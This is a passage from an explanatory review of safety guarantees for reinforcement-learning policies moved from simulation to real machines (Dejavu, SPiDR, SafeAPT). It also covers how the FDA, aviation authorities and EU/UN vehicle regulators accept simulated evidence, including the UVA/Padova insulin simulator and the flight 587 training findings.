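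If a candidate is rejected, the program tests the next one on the same runs and collects more only if necessary. It fixes the error shares before collecting any of these runs, and it must not use the runs or the test results to train or choose the next candidate. Otherwise a candidate could pass by fitting chance patterns in those runs.

### Twenty runs in three simulated worlds

Tangri and Calliess tested the method on three tasks, with 20 training runs for each. The "real" environments were also simulations, with settings that made them more dangerous than the training simulator. The last column shows how much of the total weight remained after capping.

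| Task | What has a cost | How "reality" differed | "Real" steps used, on average | Weight kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running robot | Exceeding 3.21 m/s | Stronger motors, less damping | 9.57 million | 80% |
| Navigation | Entering a hazard zone | Stronger motors, less damping, actions one step late | 8.65 million | 92% |
| Icy lake | Stepping on an icy tile | Moves succeeded 30–40% of the time, not 50% | 0.80 million | 98% |

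Dejavu kept to its overall error limit of 10% on all three tasks. An older testing method was also safe but barely improved on its starting policy. A method that learned directly in the "real" environment earned the most reward but frequently used policies that exceeded the cost limit. SPiDR stayed safe but earned less reward than Dejavu. The researchers had tuned SPiDR's penalty for each task with trials in the "real" environment.

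Twenty runs are too few to confirm the 10% error limit. Even if none had used an unsafe policy, the true rate could be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. Support for the limit therefore comes mainly from the proof and depends on its assumptions.

One of those assumptions, that no weight ever exceeds the cap, did not hold, as the last column shows. If a fifth of the weight were missing at every step of the running task, the paper's formula would allow the true cost to exceed the estimate by up to 20, when the limit was only 5. The real error is probably much smaller, because less weight goes missing in the early steps, which count most, and the formula assumes the highest possible cost at every step with missing weight. Developers can measure the missing weight and reject a result when too much is missing.

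The proof also requires costs to have a known maximum and the first policy to be safe. The runs must be independent, start from the same range of situations and take place under conditions that don't change. Data from summer driving, for example, would not support a guarantee for winter roads. Tangri and Calliess leave changing conditions for future work, along with systems that run continuously without resetting.

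They regard the amount of data as the main limitation. At 50 steps per second, the running task would take about 53 hours of real operation. So much data is needed largely because the bets are scaled to the highest weighted cost a run could have in theory, which is about 272 with the cap. The limit of 5 is less than 2% of that, so each run without any cost increases the capital by under 1%. Even a perfect candidate would need about 430 runs to pass the first test.

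### Adapting on the real machine

Some earlier methods let the real machine try new policies but restrict which ones it may try or how much force it may use. *SafeAPT* (Kaushik, Arndt and Kyrki, 2022) first builds a large collection of policies in simulation, each suited to a different goal. It runs every policy under many simulated conditions and records the policy's lowest safety score. It then tries one policy at a time on the real robot and uses the results to correct its predictions for the others.

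For each policy, the program predicts a safety score with mean $\mu$ and uncertainty $\sigma$. It considers only policies for which

$$\mu-\kappa\sigma\ \ge\ \text{the required score}$$

and picks the one most likely to improve the result. A larger $\kappa$ makes it more cautious. With $\kappa=2$, each trial has at most a 2.3% chance of violating the safety limit, provided that the predictions and their uncertainties are accurate. Fifteen independent trials at that rate would have a total risk of nearly 30%, because this guarantee covers one trial at a time and has no shared budget like Dejavu's.

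In the physical test, a robot arm had to hit a hockey puck to a target without sending it too close to the edge of the table. The program wasn't given the friction of the surface. SafeAPT had no violations in eight repetitions of 15 shots each. A version that never corrected the simulated safety scores averaged 4.4 violations per 15 shots, even though those scores were already the worst from many simulators. Varying the simulator was therefore not enough, and the scores also had to be corrected with real results. In simulated tests, SafeAPT did occasionally break the limit, about once in every three experiments with a different robot arm.

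Held, McCarthy and colleagues (2017), in *Probabilistically Safe Policy Transfer*, limit the damage a mistake can do. The robot starts with weak motor forces and gets stronger ones only as it proves safe. If $p$ is the predicted share of unsafe runs and $D$ is the damage the developers will tolerate, the limit on torque (turning force) is

$$T=\frac{D}{p}$$

With $D$ set to 1, a robot that is unsafe in half its runs gets a torque limit of 2, and one that is unsafe in a tenth of them gets 10. The prediction accounts for the chance that the next update, or the higher torque itself, makes the robot less safe. The formula assumes that damage is proportional to torque, which is plausible for an arm that bumps into a cup but not for a robot that walks off a ledge, because the distance it falls doesn't depend on torque.

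### What each guarantee covers

A mathematically sound guarantee may not hold on the real machine. Sangeerth and Jagtap (2025), in *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function*, bound the difference between a simple model and a detailed simulator in every state, including states they never sampled. The detailed simulator stands in for the real machine, so the bound doesn't cover anything that simulator gets wrong. Collecting the data and calculating the bound took about a day and a half for a robot described by only two position coordinates.

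*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends an algorithm that keeps a policy within its safety constraints, with high probability, throughout training. The policies were trained in simulation and then worked on real humanoid and flying robots without further training. The guarantee applies only to the simulated constraints, so the robot trials are the only evidence about whether the policies meet the real ones.

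The methods that do make a promise about the real system depend on different things:

| Method | Real data needed | What the guarantee limits | What could break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPiDR | None in theory, some trials to set the penalty in practice | The policy's average cost | An effect missing from all the simulators |
| Dejavu | Thousands of runs by a policy that is already safe | The chance of ever using a policy whose average cost is too high | Weights above the cap, or changing conditions |
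| SafeAPT | A few trials of the new policies | The chance of a violation in each trial | Inaccurate safety predictions |
| Rising torque limit | Trials throughout learning | The expected damage | Damage that doesn't depend on torque |

SPiDR and Dejavu limit only the average cost, as in the ledge example, so individual episodes can still exceed the limit. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) uses a related method for offline learning, and a quarter of episodes exceeded the cost limit even for the idealised "oracle" used as a comparison. For a car, developers would have to set the limit extremely low, and the test would then need far more data to show that a policy meets it.

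Tangri and Calliess point out that SPiDR and Dejavu can work together. SPiDR can train candidates that are likely to be safe, and Dejavu can reject the unsafe ones, including any that fail because of something every simulator left out. But the first policy has no safe predecessor to collect data for it, so unless the developers know from its design that it is safe, Dejavu has to test it on its own real runs. Two of the three tasks used 256 such runs, which would have put the real system in danger if the first policy had been unsafe.

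## When do authorities accept simulated risk data as evidence of safety?

A guarantee like Dejavu's may satisfy a developer, but many safety-critical systems also need an authority's approval. The authorities that oversee insulin pumps, airline training and driverless vehicles all accept some simulated evidence for a stated purpose and within a *validated range*, the conditions in which someone has compared the simulator with reality and found a close enough match. *Credibility assessment* is the regulators' term for judging whether a simulator is good enough for its purpose.

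### Virtual patients for insulin controllers

People with type 1 diabetes produce too little insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. An artificial pancreas supplies it automatically. A sensor measures glucose, a controller calculates a dose, and a pump delivers it. An overdose can kill, so a controller can't learn the right dose by trying different ones on a patient.

In 2008, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted the UVA/Padova simulator, from the universities of Virginia and Padova, in place of animal trials of insulin controllers. The review *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development* (2026) describes the simulator's 300 virtual patients: 100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children. Each is a set of values sampled from distributions that describe real patients. The simulator's equations calculate how a meal passes through the stomach and gut, how glucose moves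 through the body, and how insulin acts on it.

The simulator also models errors in the sensor and the pump. *Evaluation of blood glucose level control in type 1 diabetic patients* (2022) describes a simulation as a loop linking a virtual patient, a sensor, a controller and a pump. Developers can therefore test their own controller on imperfect readings. According to a 2012 review, *Diabetes Technology*, a simulated day takes less than two seconds. At that speed, one computer could simulate a month for all 300 patients in about five hours.

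The simulator's developers chose the virtual patients' weights, daily insulin doses and other characteristics to approximate the variety among real patients. The 2026 review reports that simulated glucose levels agreed with measured ones. At first, however, the simulator was validated only for a single meal. *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* (2026) explains that the 2008 and 2013 versions left out daily changes in the body's response to insulin and the early-morning rise in glucose, so the same meal produced the same glucose curve at breakfast and at dinner.

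In 2017, Visentin and colleagues introduced a version that added these rhythms, and its daily glucose curves closely matched recordings from real sensors. Each new use still needs its own data. To compare two long-acting insulins, *In Silico Head-to-Head Comparison of Insulin Glargine 300 U/mL and Insulin Degludec* first had to add a model of how the body absorbs one of them, using data from patients who had taken repeated doses.

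The FDA's decision allowed simulation to replace animal trials but not trials in people. *Diabetes Technology* stresses that a controller's success in simulation doesn't guarantee success in patients. Simulation is used to test extreme situations and rule out poor designs. Failing in simulation can therefore be enough to reject a controller, but passing only helps it reach a human trial.

### Learned controllers and copies of the simulator

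Researchers now use the UVA/Padova simulator to train insulin controllers by reinforcement learning, often in an open-source copy. One practical reason, according to *Shortcomings in the Evaluation of Blood Glucose Forecasting*, is that the proprietary version accepts only algorithms built inside one commercial software package. *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* (2026) combined reinforcement learning with a method that plans doses by predicting their effects, and added a safety limiter. It tested this controller on ten virtual adults and ten virtual children in the open-source copy Simglucose.

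That paper cites the FDA's acceptance of UVA/Padova as a reason to trust its results. But that acceptance supports results from a copy of the simulator only to the extent that evidence shows the copy behaves like the original. Testing on 20 virtual patients instead of 300 also makes it easier to miss harm. If a controller harms one patient in 20, a random sample of 20 will include none of those patients 36% of the time.

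The version of the simulator also matters. *Towards the Integration of an Islet-Based Biosensor in Closed-Loop Therapies* used a commercial version with 33 virtual patients and no daily variation in insulin sensitivity, and acknowledges that this limits what simulations of several meals can show. A policy trained in such a version could learn to give a dose at breakfast that is suitable only in the evening.

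The FDA has since set out a general approach for medical devices in *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023), which recommends matching the evidence for a model to the risk of relying on it. The guidance draws on an engineering standard, V&V 40, which defines this risk by how much a decision depends on the model and how much harm a wrong decision could do. A model that helps to choose a pump's casing therefore needs less evidence than one that replaces a safety trial.

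Lenz (2022), a commentary on the 2021 draft guidance, quotes the FDA's complaint that submissions "often lack a clear rationale for why models can be considered credible". The final guidance covers models based on physics or known mechanisms, such as UVA/Padova's equations. It does not cover standalone machine-learning models, according to MedTech Intelligence's *FDA Publishes Final Guidance on Assessing Credibility of CM&S in Device Submissions*. A company that replaced the virtual patients with a world model learned from glucose recordings could not use this guidance to show that the model is credible.

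### What pilots learned from an unrealistic exercise

Airlines use simulators to train pilots for situations too dangerous to practise with passengers aboard. One is a *stall*, in which the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle. Another is an *upset*, in which the aircraft unintentionally rolls or pitches far outside its normal range. The simulator calculates the aircraft's motion from aerodynamic data, much of it from test flights. Test pilots avoid the most extreme states, so data are often scarcest for the states this training covers.

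On 12 November 2001, American Airlines flight 587 lost its tail fin shortly after take-off and crashed into a residential area of New York, killing 265 people. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *In-Flight Separation of Vertical Stabilizer, American Airlines Flight 587* (2004) attributes the loss of the fin to the first officer's rudder movements. After the plane met turbulence in another aircraft's wake, he pushed the rudder pedals back and forth so hard that the load on the fin exceeded what it was designed to withstand.

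The airline had trained its pilots to recover from upsets, partly in a simulator exercise with a very steep roll. In findings published by the FAA (2022), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) said the exercise could have given the first officer an exaggerated idea of what wake turbulence does to an airliner and led him to associate it with aggressive recovery techniques. The board also found that the exercise could have taught him to use the controls in ways that would produce a very different and confusing response in real flight. Slides from the NTSB meeting call this possible "negative training", which means practice that makes a person worse at the real task.

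The board found that the first officer already tended to overreact to wake turbulence, and it did not conclude that the simulator caused the crash. It named two contributing factors: the design of the aircraft's rudder system and parts of the training programme. According to a letter from the NTSB, the staff's draft had listed the training first, the vice chairman reversed the order, and two members voted against the change.

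A policy can learn the wrong lesson in the same way if its simulator exaggerates a hazard or responds wrongly to the controls.

US rules later made the validated range explicit. In 2013, the FAA required airlines to train pilots in full stalls and upset recovery by March 2019, and in 2016 it set standards for the simulators. For full stall training, the aerodynamic model generally has to remain valid to at least ten degrees beyond the angle of attack at which the wing stalls. A pilot with suitable experience also has to fly the simulator and judge whether it behaves like the aircraft, because flight data alone may not be enough to tell.

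For upset training, the simulator's documentation has to distinguish between conditions supported by flight tests, those supported by wind tunnels or calculation, and those based on extrapolation. The instructor must be able to see when an exercise leaves the validated range. This guards against weak aerodynamic data, but it can't correct an exercise that exaggerates how violently wake turbulence rolls an airliner, so someone also has to check that the scenario is realistic.

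### What a vehicle manufacturer has to document

The European Union describes the checks in more detail in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of driverless vehicles, including shuttles on set routes and cars that park themselves. Its rules on virtual testing cover the whole *toolchain*, meaning all the programs used to simulate the vehicle, its sensors and its surroundings. The assessment must define the conditions in which the toolchain may support approval.

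A manufacturer that wants to use simulation to show that its shuttle stops for a pedestrian must describe the test's objective and the models' assumptions and known limitations. It must also justify how far the simulation may differ from reality and still serve that objective. The assessors then consider how severe the consequences of an error would be and how strongly the simulated results influence the driving system. Some programs need a full assessment, some need none, and the assessors can decide on the rest.

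The manufacturer documents the data its models are based on and how it adjusted the models to fit that data. It stores every version of the toolchain that produced data for approval and links each result to the version that produced it. A model with random elements must repeat a run exactly when needed, so that engineers can replay a rare failure. The manufacturer must also show that the people who validate and use the toolchain are competent.

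*Verification* is the check that the programs solve their own equations correctly. A vehicle that brakes as hard as its tyres allow stops in a distance of

$$d=\frac{v^2}{2\mu g}$$

where $v$ is its speed, $\mu$ is the friction between tyres and road, and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. At 10 metres per second and a friction of 0.7, the answer is 7.3 metres. A simulator that moves forward in steps of a tenth of a second, and holds the speed constant within each step, gives a distance about half a metre too long. The manufacturer has to estimate such errors and keep them small enough not to affect the validation.

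It also has to find out which inputs matter most. In this formula, a 10% higher speed increases the stopping distance by 21%, and 10% less friction increases it by 11%. But a vehicle can measure its speed far more accurately than the friction of the road ahead, so friction may contribute more to the uncertainty in the result.

*Validation* compares the simulation with the real world. The manufacturer chooses the measures, such as stopping distance or when braking starts, and sets how closely the simulation must match reality. It may validate the sensors, the vehicle and the surroundings separately or together. In the earlier tests with a small car, a simulator with nearly perfect lidar data missed every collision caused by faulty detection, which shows why validating them together matters.

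Finally, the manufacturer estimates how uncertain the results are and adds a safety margin where needed. If friction could be anywhere from 0.6 to 0.8, the shuttle could take between 6.4 and 8.5 metres to stop. It travels 1.2 metres further at a friction of 0.6 than at 0.7, so a shuttle that stops one metre short of the pedestrian at 0.7 would hit the pedestrian at 0.6. The margin at 0.7 therefore has to exceed 1.2 metres. Errors in a complete system can be much larger. In the Californian track test with a near miss, the real car came almost four metres closer to the pedestrian than in any simulated run.

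All this goes into a "simulation handbook", which the manufacturer must maintain for as long as it uses the toolchain. The authority reviews the documents and may run physical tests of its own.

### What the EU rules leave to the manufacturer

The regulation sets no general limit on how far simulation may depart from reality. The manufacturer proposes the measures, thresholds and validation scenarios, and the authority may not overrule the manufacturer's judgement of the staff's expertise. This flexibility allows the regulation to cover very different vehicles, but two companies could comply with simulators of very different accuracy.

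The validation scenarios must be sufficient for the toolchain to "perform in the same manner" in scenarios that weren't validated, a requirement that is also hard to satisfy. Comparing the simulation with real tests on dry asphalt can support a prediction for slightly different dry asphalt, but it can't show that the model is accurate on ice, where other physics applies.

Reports on vehicles in use can later reveal such errors. Manufacturers must report without delay any crash that injures someone or causes serious damage. They have a month to report certain other problems that need fixing, such as driving outside the conditions the system was designed for. Their yearly report must show whether the vehicles' record is consistent with the safety performance assessed before approval. Under the regulation, manufacturers are also asked to report newly identified hazardous scenarios, which they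 can add to their simulations.

Regulators also limit the number of vehicles. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added detailed rules for automated valet parking at up to 30 kilometres per hour, as a step towards approving it in unlimited numbers. Other driverless vehicles remain limited to small series, with at most 1,500 registrations per type each year. This cap restricts how many vehicles a mistaken approval can put on the road, whether or not the approval relied on simulated evidence. The amendment left the rules on simulation unchanged.

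### The United Nations rules in late 2026

In June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle standards approved rules for fully autonomous driving. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) describes them as the first global regulations on the subject. The rules are split into two texts because countries belong to different treaties. UN Regulation 185 falls under a 1958 treaty whose members recognise one another's vehicle approvals, and Global Technical Regulation 26 falls under a 1998 treaty whose members include the United States.

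Regulation 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. The UN (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July and gave them six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members object, it will take effect around the end of January 2027. The global technical regulation has no direct force in national law. *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), from the US road safety agency NHTSA, explains that each country decides how much of it to adopt and can notify the forum if it cannot incorporate the text.

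The UN texts rely more on company safety management, a *safety case* and monitoring in service than on pass-or-fail criteria, according to session reports in *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) from GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. A safety case is a structured argument that the system is safe, with evidence for each claim. Assessors therefore have to judge whether the simulated evidence supports a particular claim, such as "the vehicle yields to pedestrians at night".

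Simulation alone isn't enough to show that a vehicle is safe. Regulation 185 requires assessors to check "the combined coverage of the testing results" from virtual, track and real-world tests, according to the extracts in Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*. Coverage means how fully the tests represent the situations the vehicle will face, including those at the edge of its permitted conditions. Foretellix sells software for measuring coverage, so it has an interest in the requirement, but the quoted provisions are specific. A company has to explain how it chose its scenarios and set a target for coverage, and can't simply report a large number of simulated miles.

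The documentation under the draft global regulation resembles the EU's. London, who works for a simulator company, lists its contents in *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*: each toolchain's scope, limitations and assumptions, estimates of numerical error, and explanations for any differences between simulated and real results. London notes that the draft sets no minimum accuracy and instead requires evidence proportionate to the risk, partly because the industry has no agreed way to measure a simulator's quality.

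Governments were still working on gaps in the rules in October 2026. GlobalAutoRegs lists a British paper on requirements in Regulation 185 that have no matching assessment, and vice versa. Japan proposed separate work on *end-to-end* driving systems, in which one AI model handles everything from the camera image to the driving decision. Failures in these systems are hard to explain or reproduce, and a validated simulator helps with neither if it can show only that the vehicle crashed.

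### How much should simulation replace?

The three sectors put similar conditions on simulators that serve different purposes.

| | Insulin controllers | Airline pilots | Driverless vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted purpose | Replacing animal trials | Training for stalls and upsets | Supporting a request for approval |
| Validated range | One meal at first, later a full day | Conditions backed by flight or wind-tunnel data | Conditions covered by the validation scenarios |
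| Comparison with reality | Measured glucose levels | Flight data and experienced pilots' judgement | Measurements from real vehicles |
| What simulation does not replace | Trials in people | Flight tests of the aircraft | Track tests, road tests and monitoring in service |

A good reason to accept more simulated evidence is that the alternatives may be weaker. Animal tests also rely on a stand-in for a person, and an animal's response to insulin can differ from a child's. A track test cannot establish how often a car kills someone, which Kalra and Paddock calculated would take hundreds of millions of miles of driving. Without simulation, an authority would have to judge many rare hazards from a few staged tests or none. Simulation also lets the authority replay a failure, or change one condition and see whether the outcome changes.

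UN working groups are discussing simulation as an optional replacement for physical tests in other vehicle regulations. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the participants had not yet agreed on how credible a simulator must be, what safety margins to require or how to qualify the people who assess it. A European Commission proposal listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) would also allow authorities to use virtual tests to confirm a manufacturer's claims, on the expectation that the tests stay within the toolchain's scope and capability.

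The objection to accepting simulated data is that developers can validate a simulator most easily where it is least needed, because they have plenty of real data on ordinary meals, level flight and dry roads but little on the states that kill people. A confirmatory test in the same simulator would also repeat its errors.

Dozens of academic groups have used the UVA/Padova simulator, which makes their results easier to compare. But if they keep adjusting their controllers until they do well on the same virtual patients, simulated scores can improve faster than the treatment of real patients. Testing on new virtual patients would expose a controller that fits the original ones too closely, but not one that does well only because of an error in the equations behind all the virtual patients.

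The harm from wrongly accepting simulated data also depends on what testing follows. After a simulated insulin trial, researchers can start with a few volunteers under medical supervision, so they may catch a simulator error before the device reaches the public. Driverless vehicles can go through a similar stage, with track tests and a safety driver. If authorities let simulation replace this stage too, road users would be the first people exposed to whatever the simulator had missed. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the FIA, the international motoring federation, calls the new UN rules the start of an evolving framework and not a definitive validation of the technology.

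An authority could measure part of this risk by choosing scenes at random from those the vehicle passed in simulation and repeating them on a track. If the vehicle passed all 59 of 59 independent scenes again, the authority could conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of the simulated passes were wrong. To show that fewer than one in 1,000 were wrong, it would need about 3,000 scenes without a failure. The Californian team completed around 25 runs in half a day, and at that pace 3,000 scenes would take about 60 days on the track.
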